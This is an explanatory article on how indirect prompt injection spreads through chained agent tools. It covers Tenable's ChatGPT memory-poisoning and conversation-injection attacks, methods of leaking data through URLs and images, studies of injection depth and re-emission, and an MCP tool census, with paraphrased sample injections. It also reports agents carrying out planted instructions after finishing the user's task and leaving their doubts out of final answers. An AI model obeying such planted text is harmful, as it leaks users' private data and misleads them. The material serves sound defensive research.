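# Prompt injection in chained tool pipelines: how untrusted outputs spread, persist and take effect later

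## Tool chains, prompt injection and trust between steps

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model will read, worded to make the model do what the attacker wants instead of what the user asked for. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are language models that call tools in a loop and read the results before choosing the next step. A tool can be a web search, an email account, a program that runs code or another language model, and whatever it returns to the agent is a tool output. Agents often use several tools in a row. An agent might summarize a search result, then use the summary to decide what to look up or write next, and some products save part of the summary for another day. Text that an outsider planted in the first result can therefore influence a much later step, where nothing marks it as coming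 from an outsider.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. It converts the prompt into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a language model processes, and the model produces more tokens in reply. If the reply asks for a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again with the extended prompt. The turn ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool. When the user answers, the next turn starts with the full history, including earlier tool calls.

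He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, have a compact notation for this. With the system instructions added, it reads:

$$H_t = (S,\ U,\ A_1, O_1,\ \dots,\ A_{t-1}, O_{t-1}), \qquad A_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid H_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the context at step $t$. It contains the system instructions $S$, the user's request $U$, and each earlier action $A_i$ (usually a tool call with its arguments) and its output $O_i$. The model $\pi$ samples the next action from a distribution that depends on all of $H_t$.

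Tool outputs also stay in the context for a long time. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the servers can reuse earlier computation. A page the agent opened at step 2 is normally still in the context at step 40. It stays there until the history grows too long and the program replaces that history with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

### Indirect prompt injection

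The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early work mostly assumed that the attacker was a user typing to a chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described attacks in which the user is innocent and the hostile text sits in a web page or email that the model retrieves while doing the user's task. The paper named this indirect prompt injection.

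The researchers built a test chat application on GPT-4 with tools for searching, opening web addresses, handling email, reading an address book and storing notes. Planted instructions got the model to forward a poisoned email to the user's contacts. In another trial, the model wrote part of the attack into its notes, and a new session that read them came under the attacker's control again. Microsoft's Bing Chat, a live product, followed instructions hidden in a web page's source code. These were single demonstrations on 2023 systems, without success rates, so they show that the attack is possible but give little indication of how often it works.

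In the notation above, the attacker changes one entry, replacing the output $O_t$ with $O'_t$. This changes the context to $H'_{t+1}$, from which the model generates its next action. The user's request, the system instructions and the model do not change.

David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains the root cause of prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers have a reliable defence, the parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the user's data so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and uses all of them to predict the next token.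 In the article's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. The model treats that line as an instruction, although it is part of the data.

Developers tag each stretch of text with its role (system, user, tool and so on) and train models to treat tool text only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well the tags work in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four models to detect which role tag surrounded a piece of text, then put user-style messages inside tool tags. The classifiers still scored the messages as user text at 76–88%, and as tool text at no more than 20%. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the planted command scored lowest as user text, and 70%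 of the time when it scored highest.

The four models are mid-sized, so those figures may not carry over to the largest systems. A missing boundary also doesn't mean that a model obeys everything it reads. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, a plain fake user command on a web page succeeded in 26% of trials with one model and 0–2% with each of the others. They attribute this resistance to models having learned what known attacks look like, which helps less against new wording.

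*ASIDE* (2025) proposes building the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model. It rotates the internal vectors for data tokens so that they differ from those for instruction tokens from the first layer on. Someone still has to decide which tokens are data, which is hard in a tool chain because even a model's own summary of a web page would have to count as data.

### A search, a summary and an email

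Suppose a user asks an agent to find out what people say about the leading invoicing programs, summarise it, and email Ana in accounts a recommendation based on the summary. The agent needs perhaps five steps.

| Step | What comes back to the agent | Where an outsider's text can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Titles, links and short extracts | Page owners write the titles and the text behind the extracts |
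| Open a page | The page's text, or a summary of it | The page's owner, and anyone who can post a review or comment there |
| Write the summary | The agent's own words | No new entry, but earlier claims and wording carry over |
| Look up Ana's address | A contact record | Free-text fields, if somebody outside supplied the record |
| Send the email | A confirmation | No new entry before sending; a reply would bring in fresh outside text |

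Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) point out in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* that tools often return more than the agent needs. An agent that wants one email address from a contact record may also get a phone number, a description and a comments field, and these extra fields are a convenient place to plant text.

Sending the email is the consequential action in this job, meaning a tool call or message with an effect outside the model's context. An attacker can exploit the job in two ways, which He and colleagues call control-flow and data-flow attacks. In a control-flow attack, the planted text triggers a tool call that the job never required, such as forwarding the user's inbox to a stranger. In a data-flow attack, the agent makes only the calls the user wanted, but the attacker changes what goes into them, so Ana gets her email and it recommends the attacker's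 program. Removing unneeded tools stops the inbox theft but not the bad recommendation. A made-up but plausible claim about a rival program's security record might be enough for the data-flow attack, even if the planted text contains no command.

### Flat and nested chains

In a flat chain, one model reads every raw output. The review page goes into the agent's context word for word, next to the user's request, and is still there when the agent writes to Ana.

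In a nested chain such as summarise(search(query)), a second model reads the pages and returns only a summary, so the pages never enter the main agent's context. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way when it opens a web page. According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), a developer's account, the tool downloads the page, converts it to plain text, trims it if it is long, and passes it with the agent's question to a small, fast model, which returns a concise answer. Claude Code can also delegate a whole task to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. According to Anthropic's documentation, the parent agent does not see the subagent's intermediate tool calls.

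Anthropic lists the separate context for web pages among its safeguards, as a way to keep malicious prompts out of the main conversation. It does keep the raw page out, but the second model reads that page with the same lack of a boundary, and whatever it writes becomes an output $O_t$ in the main agent's history. The main agent also can no longer look at the page and notice that a sentence in the summary came from an anonymous comment.

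How much a hostile page can still achieve depends on how much the second model may return. *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, sets a tight limit. Its reader opens an untrusted bug report without access to the main agent's files or network, and may answer only with one of three words fixed in advance. A report that takes over the reader completely can still make it return the wrong word, but this gives the report at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of influence per call, provided that timing and errors reveal nothing more. One word would be useless to the office manager, who asked for a summary, but a paragraph of free text has room for a false claim, a link or an instruction.

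### Implicit trust

Implicit trust means accepting an output because of the component that delivered it, regardless of who wrote the content. Both the agent and the developer who decides which outputs to check can make this mistake.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that "an audited connector isn't the same as audited data". A connector is an add-on that links an agent to an outside service. One for the code-hosting site GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a poisoned README file into the model's context. The article also warns that in nested chains, planted text gains trust as it moves up if developers rank a subagent's report above raw tool results because it came from "us". *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) counts everything a tool returns as untrusted, including the output of tools the agent had good reason to call.

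*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, distinguishes influence from evidence, since an output can lead to a decision without giving any good reason for it. A user can see from a log that the recommendation to Ana drew on a search result, but not whether that result should have been believed.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how readily agents accept what tools return. They altered the part of the tool's output that carried the answer and counted how often the false content reached the agent's final answer. Across 14 models, plausible errors reached the final answer in 68.0% of cases for web search, 40.1% for a subagent's summaries and 35.5% for a code executor. Some of this is expected, since agents use tools to find out what they don't know. But on items that the models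 got right without a tool, the rates were still 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5% respectively.

Six models in the study received the same wrong calculations either as the code executor's result or as information from the user. They adopted 40.2% of the errors when these came from the code executor and 1.8% when they came from the user. The two set-ups differed in other ways as well, so the label alone may not explain the whole gap. With search results and subagent summaries, the models accepted false text from the user about as readily as from the tool. So only one of the three tools provides evidence that the models implicitly trusted the tool more than the user, and the results for the other two suggest a more general credulity. These results concern planted errors, and agents may not obey planted commands at the same rates.

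Models tend to leave their doubts out of their final answers. Two of the models, whose full reasoning was available, mentioned a conflict in that reasoning in 88–96% of the runs in which they went on to report the executor's wrong number. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false content warned the user. A downstream step that received such an answer would usually get the error without a warning.

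### Precedents in ordinary computer security

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler had permission to write files in its own directory to keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let it overwrite the company's billing records.

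Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to keep them apart. His solution was to attach authority to each request. For the debugging file, the compiler would use a "capability" supplied by the user, which both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. An agent that reads a stranger's page while it has access to the user's mailbox is in the same position as the compiler. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because their flaw, unlike the classical one, may never have a complete fix.

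Stored cross-site scripting adds a delay. An attacker posts a comment containing code on a website, and the site saves it. Days later, another visitor opens the page, and their browser runs the code with the site's permissions because it implicitly trusts what the site delivers. An agent that saves outside text to its memory can set up the same sequence. Web developers deal with the problem by encoding the comment so that the browser displays it as text instead of running it. Nobody has an equivalent encoding for English sentences, which a model must interpret to use.

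Taint tracking is a defence that marks data from an untrusted source as tainted, copies the mark to everything computed from that data, and raises an alarm if a marked value reaches a sensitive operation. The copying is the difficult part. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) applied ordinary taint analysers, which examine source code without running it, to real agent software. In GPT-Researcher, an agent that gathers web pages, the analyser Pysa lost track of the taint at the function that fetches the page. Pysa could not work out which function the code was calling, so it fell back on a rule that passes taint only from a call's inputs to its result, and this call had no inputs.

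Data is even harder to trace through a language model, since any word of the output may depend on any word of the context. One answer is to mark the whole agent as tainted as soon as it reads anything untrusted. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) works through a small case in which an agent holds a user's secret and summarises an incoming email. The email tells the model to fetch the attacker's web address with the secret attached. Reading the email taints the agent, so the surrounding program immediately withdraws the fetch tool, and the request fails however persuasive the email is. The user still gets the summary, which needs no tools. In the office manager's case, withdrawing the email tool at the first search result would stop the theft of the inbox, but Ana would never get her recommendation. Finer rules need an origin label, which is a record of where each piece of data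 came from, kept outside the model's control.

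## How injected text passes from a search to a summary to the next tool

In the previous section's example, an agent compares invoicing programs, writes a summary and emails Ana in accounts a recommendation. In this section's version, the maker of one program has posted a comment under a popular review article. The comment falsely claims that a rival program leaked customer data, and it links to a download page that the maker controls. It also asks AI assistants to recommend the maker's program and to copy an outside address into any email about it.

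The attacker has picked an article that ranks well, but the search results probably don't include the attacker's comment below it. When the agent opens the article, the tool returns the text and comments as one block. The model then writes the summary, and whatever it keeps from the comment becomes part of the agent's own notes. Looking up Ana's address adds nothing from the attacker. The model then has to fill in the recipient, subject and body of an email, and anything the summary kept from the comment can end up in those fields.

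The comment can reach the email through either the summary or the raw page in a flat chain, but only through the summary in a nested chain.

### Three forms of transfer

In the simplest case, the summary contains the planted text word for word. The model might quote the comment as a user's opinion, or include the request to copy in the outside address in a list of next steps. A filter that looks for known attack wording is most likely to catch the text in this form.

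The model can also restate an instruction as a fact or a recommendation. The request to recommend the program becomes a finding that users recommend it, and the request to copy in an outside address becomes a remark that buyers normally copy in the vendor's support desk. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this rewriting in notes that an agent saves for later. Such a note can keep the trigger or target of an action while looking like the user's own preference or a confirmed procedure, so the attack can survive a filter that deletes the original command. A summary written in the middle of a job can have the same effect without long-term storage.

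The attacker may instead get only a single value into the summary, such as a link, a recipient or an amount. For example, the summary may be accurate except for a download link that leads to the attacker's page. This is the data-flow attack from the previous section. Values probably survive rewriting better than sentences do, because a model that paraphrases a paragraph still has to copy a web address or an account number exactly. If the page was the agent's only source for the value, the agent has nothing to check it against.

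Some of these forms are easier to notice afterwards than others. A copied command often leads to an extra tool call, which may stand out in a log. A changed link is harder to notice because the sequence of calls is still what the user intended, and Ana still gets one email from the right sender at the right time.

### What the summary leaves out

On the page, the comment appears below the article under a stranger's username, and it may be pushy or badly written. A careful reader would use those clues to judge it. The agent's summary restates the comment in an even tone and usually omits the clues, including who wrote it, so the text looks safer than it did on the page.

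Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) measured a harmless version of this loss in *LaunderBench*. They wrote 100 sets of web pages about fictional subjects. In each set, several pages repeated a claim that came from a single weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. When asked directly about the source, GPT-4o judged it correctly in 97 of the 100 cases, but its summaries often left that judgement out. When the next step received only the summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's judgement as a label reduced that number to 3.

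The way source information was presented to the next step also mattered. GPT-4o-mini, which made this mistake most often, still made it in 22 of 30 cases when the researchers gave it a map of which page cited which, but in none when they told it that the source was weak. Plain warnings also worked. When a page carried an editor's note that the figure was unverified, none of the twelve models in the study presented the claim as established more than 4% of the time.

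The study had no attacker, and it scored overconfident answers, not tool calls. When models read the pages themselves, the stronger ones did much better. Five of the twelve made the mistake in 0–5% of cases, compared with 29–96% for the other seven. That skill is of limited use to the main model in a nested chain, because it relies on the summariser to report that a claim came from an anonymous comment, and injected text can instruct the summariser to leave that out.

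Even without an attack, summaries can gain false authority by including unsupported approvals. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found such approvals in up to 1.3% of the summaries that two models wrote of their own work on new test tasks. Half of the cases Chu traced followed a comment by someone with no power to approve anything.

### Tenable's attack on ChatGPT

In November 2025 the security company Tenable published *HackedGPT*, a study of seven flaws and techniques in ChatGPT, a live product with a nested chain. The researchers combined several of them into complete attacks.

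ChatGPT can save facts about a user as memories, which it adds to the main model's standing instructions in every conversation. The researchers concluded from their experiments that the main model passes web addresses to a second model, SearchGPT, instead of opening the pages itself, and that SearchGPT has no access to the memories or the conversation. In their example, a saved preference for emojis affected ChatGPT's ordinary replies but not SearchGPT's. ChatGPT sometimes shows the user SearchGPT's answer unchanged and sometimes rewrites it first.

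The researchers set up blogs and left instructions in the comment section. When they asked ChatGPT to summarise a blog post, SearchGPT read the comments along with the article and followed the instructions. They also built a website on an obscure topic and showed the planted text only to OpenAI's browsing software. An innocent question about the topic led SearchGPT to the site, so the user didn't have to name a page.

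In one of the attacks, the attacker only had to control SearchGPT. The comment made SearchGPT end its summary with a link to a malicious site. The main model did not have to follow any injected instructions, because the attack relied on the user trusting the summary and clicking the link. This is a changed value, in the terms used above, and the attack worked on both ChatGPT 4o and GPT-5.

Stealing private data was harder, because SearchGPT had none. The researchers therefore used the comment to make SearchGPT end its summary with instructions for ChatGPT. The summary became part of the conversation as ChatGPT's output. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT reread the conversation and followed the instructions. Tenable calls this "Conversation Injection". A display bug let the researchers hide the instructions from the user while leaving them readable to the model. They demonstrated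 the attack on GPT-5, sending the user's private information to a server that stood in for the attacker's.

The effect of such an injection ends with the conversation, so the researchers used SearchGPT's output to make ChatGPT update its memories. ChatGPT stored a memory that the user wanted every response to include the data leak. It then treated the outsider's instruction as the user's preference and followed it in later conversations. The published demonstration used ChatGPT 4o.

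These demonstrations show that planted text could get from a blog comment through an isolated model into the main model's memory, but they don't include success rates.

#### Why the isolation failed

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, a separate advisory on the memory attack, presumes that OpenAI isolated the browsing model, SearchGPT, to reduce the risk from hostile pages. The isolation limited what SearchGPT could read but put no comparable limit on what it could write. Its free text went to the main model, which had the memories and the tool for changing them.

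The injected instructions also appeared in what looked like ChatGPT's own earlier reply, so training a model to distrust tool outputs would probably have helped little.

The isolation still made the attack harder, because a hostile page could not extract the user's memories through SearchGPT alone. The attacker also needed the main model to follow the injected instructions. A narrower channel between the two models would have made the attack even harder.

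#### OpenAI's response

Tenable started reporting the flaws to OpenAI in December 2024. The most clearly documented fix was for a flaw outside the summary chain, in which a link to ChatGPT could contain a prompt that the site submitted as soon as the user clicked. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), OpenAI completed a first fix in April 2025, but Tenable found in May that the problem persisted. In July, OpenAI replied that it had added protection against automatic submission and improved its check on links.

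The advisory on the memory attack lists no solution, and neither do Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025), on planted search results, and *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), on a way around the link check. All three timelines end in March 2025. By November, Tenable had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws and had confirmed that several still worked on GPT-5. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* reports the same, but neither it nor Tenable makes clear whether OpenAI had stopped the main model from following instructions in SearchGPT's text.

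OpenAI's later measures mostly address what happens after an injection has worked. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a safeguard that lets the agent automatically fetch only web addresses that an independent index has already found on the public web. The article says that lists of trusted sites are not enough because a trusted site can redirect a visitor elsewhere. Tenable had used this weakness. The article also says that the safeguard doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

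OpenAI argues in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective injections now resemble social engineering and that input filters usually miss them. Its example, a 2025 email written like a routine follow-up from a colleague, worked in 50% of tests with one particular user request. OpenAI concludes that developers should limit the damage a misled agent can do. Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting released in June 2026, follows this approach by limiting outgoing network requests. Planted text can still reach the model and affect the accuracy of its answers, according to an OpenAI help page quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2026).

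### Reading, re-emission and obedience

An attack that goes through a summary needs three things to happen. The model that handles the page has to read the planted text, the summary has to re-emit it in some form, and the main agent has to obey it. Obedience here includes acting on a planted claim as well as following a command. The chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{re-emitted} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{re-emitted})$$

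The vertical bar means "given that", so the last factor counts only runs in which the planted text made it into the summary.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent opens the review page in 80% of runs, the summary carries over something from the comment in 40% of those, and the main agent acts on it in half of those. The attack then succeeds in 16% of runs ($0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.16$).

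The figure of 40% can combine forms of transfer that work very differently. Suppose the summary copies the command in 10% of cases and restates it as a recommendation in 30%, and the main agent obeys a copied command 20% of the time but accepts a recommendation 60% of the time. The total is the same:

$$0.8 \times (0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.6) = 0.16$$

A filter that caught every copied command would remove only the first term in the brackets, and the attack would still succeed in 14.4% of runs. With other numbers, the filter could lower the success rate much more, so a defender needs to know which form the injected text takes as well as how often it gets through.

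The formula applies only to a nested chain, because in a flat chain the raw page gives the attacker another chance. Multiplying a reading rate from one study by an obedience rate from another is also unreliable, since both rates depend on the task, the model and the wording of the attack.

### Attacks that the agent resisted and attacks it never met

A low success rate can mean that an agent resisted the planted text or that it never called the tool containing it. Rashidi (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*. The study used 20 office tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarising a report, each designed around a sequence of three tools. Rashidi planted a command in the output of one tool at a time and varied that tool's position in the sequence, which the study calls injection depth. An attack counted as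 successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address or a file path, appeared in the arguments of a tool call that takes an action. There was no summariser in between, so success depended only on whether the agent read the command and followed it.

The results for GPT-4o-mini, with 20 runs at each depth, were:

| Injection depth | Attack succeeded | Agent resisted | Tool never reached |
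|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The success rate falls from 60% to 20%, 10% and then zero. Most of the drop between depths 1 and 2 comes from agents that finished early. In one task, the user asked which meetings they had that week, and the agent answered after checking the calendar once. When the command was planted in the contact list, the next tool in the sequence, the agent never saw it.

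Rashidi writes each success rate as the chance of meeting the planted text times the chance of following it:

- Depth 1: $0.90 \times 0.67 = 0.60$
- Depth 2: $0.35 \times 0.57 = 0.20$
- Depth 3: $0.35 \times 0.29 = 0.10$

The second factor also falls, perhaps because an agent becomes harder to divert once it has read a few harmless outputs. Rashidi offers this as a hypothesis, and the evidence is thin. The figures for depths 2 and 3 come from seven runs each, and the runs that got that far may also have involved different kinds of task.

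The counts are also flawed because Rashidi inferred from the number of tool calls whether an agent had encountered the planted text. An agent that made two calls without using the affected tool would therefore count as having resisted. The agents also did not always follow the planned order. In one of the two successes at depth 3, the agent called the affected tool first.

The zeros at depths 4 and 5 are weak evidence about long chains because every task needed at most three tools, so an agent could reach those depths only by making extra calls. Rashidi suggests that cleaning just the first tool output would have prevented 67% of the successful attacks, but that figure also depends on how short the tasks were. In the four file tasks, where the agent normally had to search for a file before reading it, attacks succeeded in two of four runs at depth 1 and three of four at depth 2. The invoicing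 job is more like the file tasks, because the hostile comment arrives with the second tool output and the agent can hardly write a useful summary without opening a page.

The attack never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, at any depth. At depth 1, the model made no tool calls in 9 of the 20 runs, so it could not have read the planted text. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not carry out the attack, but 11 runs are too few to rule out a true attack success rate of around a quarter at that depth. An agent that answers without using its tools is also of little use to someone who needs current information.

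Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, found a similar pattern on AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks for agents. In runs with four rounds of tool use, attacks that entered in the first round succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the second round, 5.9% for the third and zero for the fourth. They attribute this to persistence, since the model rereads early text before every later decision. The zero for the fourth round is weak evidence for this explanation, because no tool call remained for the text to influence.

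### How often planted text survives a summary

Few studies measure re-emission directly. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) comes close. In its test, models summarised pages containing 100 different injections from the real web, and the researchers checked by hand whether the model followed the injection instead of summarising. The test doesn't measure how often an otherwise normal summary passes a planted claim to the next tool. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) replaces top search results with pages that promote a planted claim, but scores only the agent's final answer. *SafeSearch* (2025) likewise compares an agent's responses with and without search. A claim missing from the final answer could have disappeared in the summary or later.

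Wang (2026) measured this most directly in *Kill-Chain Canaries*. In one test, an agent opened a web page containing injected text with a random code in it, then saved a summary to a shared store. A second agent read the summary and sent a report. A program checked whether the code appeared in the saved summary, in what the second agent read, and in an outgoing message. Both agents ran on the same model, with no added defences.

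| Model | Runs | Code survived the summary | Code reached an outgoing message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The code's survival rate ranged from 0% to 100%, and survival depended on whether the summary included the code. In all 19 runs where it did, the code also reached an outgoing message. The two Claude models read the same kind of page and left the code out every time. Wang does not establish whether this comes from their training or from the way the test presented the tools.

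However, the program looked for the exact code, so it could detect only verbatim copying. It would have counted a summary as clean if the summary dropped the code but kept a false claim or the attacker's recommendation. The zeros for the Claude models are good evidence that they did not copy an obvious malicious command, but much weaker evidence about plausible facts or changed links, which a summariser has more reason to keep. Wang also used only one type of task, openly worded commands and small samples.

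Rewording may also make planted text less effective without removing it. In a smaller test with PDF files, GPT-4o-mini served as both the agent that wrote the summary and the agent that received it. The code survived in all three runs, but the attack never succeeded. When DeepSeek wrote the summary instead, GPT-4o-mini carried out the attack in all three runs. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it into something less like a command, but this explanation is unconfirmed.

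Rashidi's results are consistent with this. Commands that claimed urgency or authority succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 60% of runs, compared with 25% for the same commands in plain wording. With 20 runs for each, the difference is just short of statistical significance. Even if the difference is real, a plain command that works a quarter of the time is still a serious risk. Neither test covers an instruction that the summary has turned into a recommendation.

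In the PDF test, Wang also had Claude Haiku read summaries that GPT-4o-mini had written. Haiku carried out the attack in two of three runs, although it had never copied the code into its own summaries. Three runs can't establish a pattern, but the result would fit a model that is less likely to follow injected instructions in a raw document than in another model's summary.

Wang's timing data partly support Wen and colleagues' argument that attacks benefit from staying in the context. When attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded, the model typically sent the attacker's message in the step right after reading the planted text, so repeated reading can't have contributed much. Most successful attacks on DeepSeek took two or three steps. In a few runs, though, DeepSeek finished the user's whole task first and carried out the attacker's instruction as its last action, up to 12 steps after reading it.

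## How ordinary tools combine to leak private data

Most of the planted text described so far changed what an agent wrote or recommended. With certain combinations of tools, planted text can also make an agent leak the user's private files, even when every tool works as intended.

Suppose an office manager's agent can read web pages, open files in the accounts folder and send email. A comment on a review page asks AI assistants to email last month's payroll to an outside address. The page reader returns the page, including the comment, and the agent follows the request. The file tool opens the payroll file, which the office manager has permission to read, and the email tool sends it to the address the agent supplies. The leak comes from what the agent passes from one tool to the next. None of the tools has a bug, so an expert who tested them one at a time would find nothing to fix.

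### The three capabilities behind a leak

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal private data through an agent: exposure to untrusted content, which can carry the attacker's instructions; access to private data; and a way to communicate with the outside world, which can carry the data to the attacker. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of these.

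One tool can have several of these capabilities. An email account holds private messages, and any stranger can add text to it by sending an email. Willison cites GitHub's official connector as a tool with all three. It could read public bug reports that anyone can write, open the user's private code, and publish proposed changes containing that code.

The capability that lets data out is often the hardest to spot. A tool that only opens web pages can also send data, because an agent can put private information into the address it requests, and the site's owner can read that address in the server's logs. In an article on its defences, Microsoft (2025) lists several other ways data can leak. If the agent's answer contains an image, the user's browser fetches the image automatically, and the image's address can contain stolen data. An attacker may also learn one bit of information from whether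 the agent called a particular tool.

The condition covers only data theft. A false claim can change the recommendation to Ana without any access to private data, and an instruction to delete files can work without a way to send data out. The condition also doesn't predict how often leaks will happen, because that depends on whether the model follows the planted text. Willison still advises users to avoid the combination entirely, since nobody knows how to reliably stop models from following such text. Taking that advice means giving up an agent that can look things up, read the user's files and send messages, which many people want.

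### How one connector opens new paths

Suppose the agent starts with a web reader, the accounts folder and a customer list. Assume also that the web reader returns stored copies of pages, so that opening one sends nothing to its owner. The office manager then adds email. The arrows show where data can flow:

```
Before:   web reader ───────┐
          accounts folder ──┼──> agent
          customer list ────┘

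After:    web reader ───────┐
          accounts folder ──┼──> agent ──> email ──> any address
          customer list ────┘
```

In the first graph, a hostile page can influence the agent, but the agent has no way to send private data out. In the second, the page can direct the agent to read either private source and email the contents to the attacker. The new connector creates two leak paths, even though the three older tools are unchanged.

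With $r$ tools that read untrusted content, $p$ that read private data and $s$ that send data out, the number of such paths is

$$N = r \times p \times s$$

Adding email raises $N$ from $1 \times 2 \times 0 = 0$ to $1 \times 2 \times 1 = 2$. If the office manager later adds a tool that reads support tickets from the public, $N$ rises to $2 \times 2 \times 1 = 4$. A tool with two capabilities counts in both groups, so a web reader that opens live pages would also count as an exit, and the agent in the first graph could already leak private data.

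When the first three tools were approved, the agent could not leak data in this way. The person who later adds email may consider only whether the email tool is safe on its own.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a format for connecting agents to tools that Anthropic introduced in 2024, makes it easy to add new tools. SecurityWeek (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools.

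The user works in a host, an application such as Claude Desktop that contains the model. The host connects to MCP servers, small programs that each offer one or more tools. Each server gives the host a list of its tools, with a name, a plain-language description and the required inputs for each. The model can choose tools from any connected server, and all their results go into the same context.

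Text from one server can shape a call to another, even if their developers have never heard of each other. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". The Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to get the user's consent before calling any tool, but acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce this requirement.

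### A census of 12,230 tools

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, studied how attackers could combine MCP tools to steal data and how common the necessary capabilities are. They divide the attack into three phases:

1. In parasitic ingestion, the agent reads the planted text while doing the user's task.
2. In privacy collection, the text leads the agent to call a tool that reads private data, such as local files or chat history.
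3. In privacy disclosure, the agent passes that data to a tool that sends it to the attacker.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for recent posts about a security conference. One post contains instructions for stealing data, presented as a routine diagnostic check. The agent follows them, reading a settings file that contains access keys for online services and emailing it to the attacker. The user still gets the posts they asked for.

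In the threat model, the attacker can only place text where a tool will fetch it and receive data at an address they control. They can't tamper with the host, the model, the servers or the network traffic, and can reach only what the victim's host may access. Zhao and colleagues blame two weaknesses in MCP: it doesn't stop retrieved text from influencing later tool calls, or limit tools to the access the current task needs.

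To measure the capabilities, the researchers collected 1,360 servers from three public directories, keeping only those packaged to run directly. These servers offered 12,230 tools. A language model read the tools' descriptions and inputs and marked which of the three capabilities each tool seemed to have. Three reviewers checked its answers and settled disagreements by majority vote, which left 5,666 candidates.

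The researchers next tested whether the tools worked as described, running them in Cursor, an AI coding editor, with prompts that named the tool to use. Where possible, they planted harmless marker data and looked for it in the logs. After another check by the language model and the reviewers, they confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total.

| Capability | Confirmed tools | Server category where it is most common |
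|---|---|---|
| Reads outside content | 487 | Social media (27.8% of servers) |
| Reads private data | 406 | Development and testing (29.1%) |
| Sends data out | 190 | Communication and email (37.0%) |

Only 19 tools had more than one capability, and two had all three. One of those two can run any command on the user's computer, so it can fetch a page, read a file or upload one. Confirmed tools appeared on 370 servers (27.2%), but only two servers covered all three capabilities. Almost every possible leak path therefore involves more than one server, so checking servers one at a time would miss it. In theory, there are about 37.6 million ways to pick one tool for each capability ($487 \times 406 \times 190$).

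### From capability to successful attack

Most of the capabilities in the census are intended functions of the tools. An email tool, for example, needs to send text to outside addresses. So 8.7% should not be read as the share of tools with a flaw, or 27.2% as the share of servers that an attacker can exploit. The census also has no data on which servers people install together or how often their agents read hostile text.

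The counts may also be too low. About 30% of the servers required accounts or tokens that the researchers couldn't easily get, and others needed complicated set-ups or didn't run reliably. Tools that the researchers couldn't test probably account for some of the drop from 5,666 candidates to 1,062 confirmed tools.

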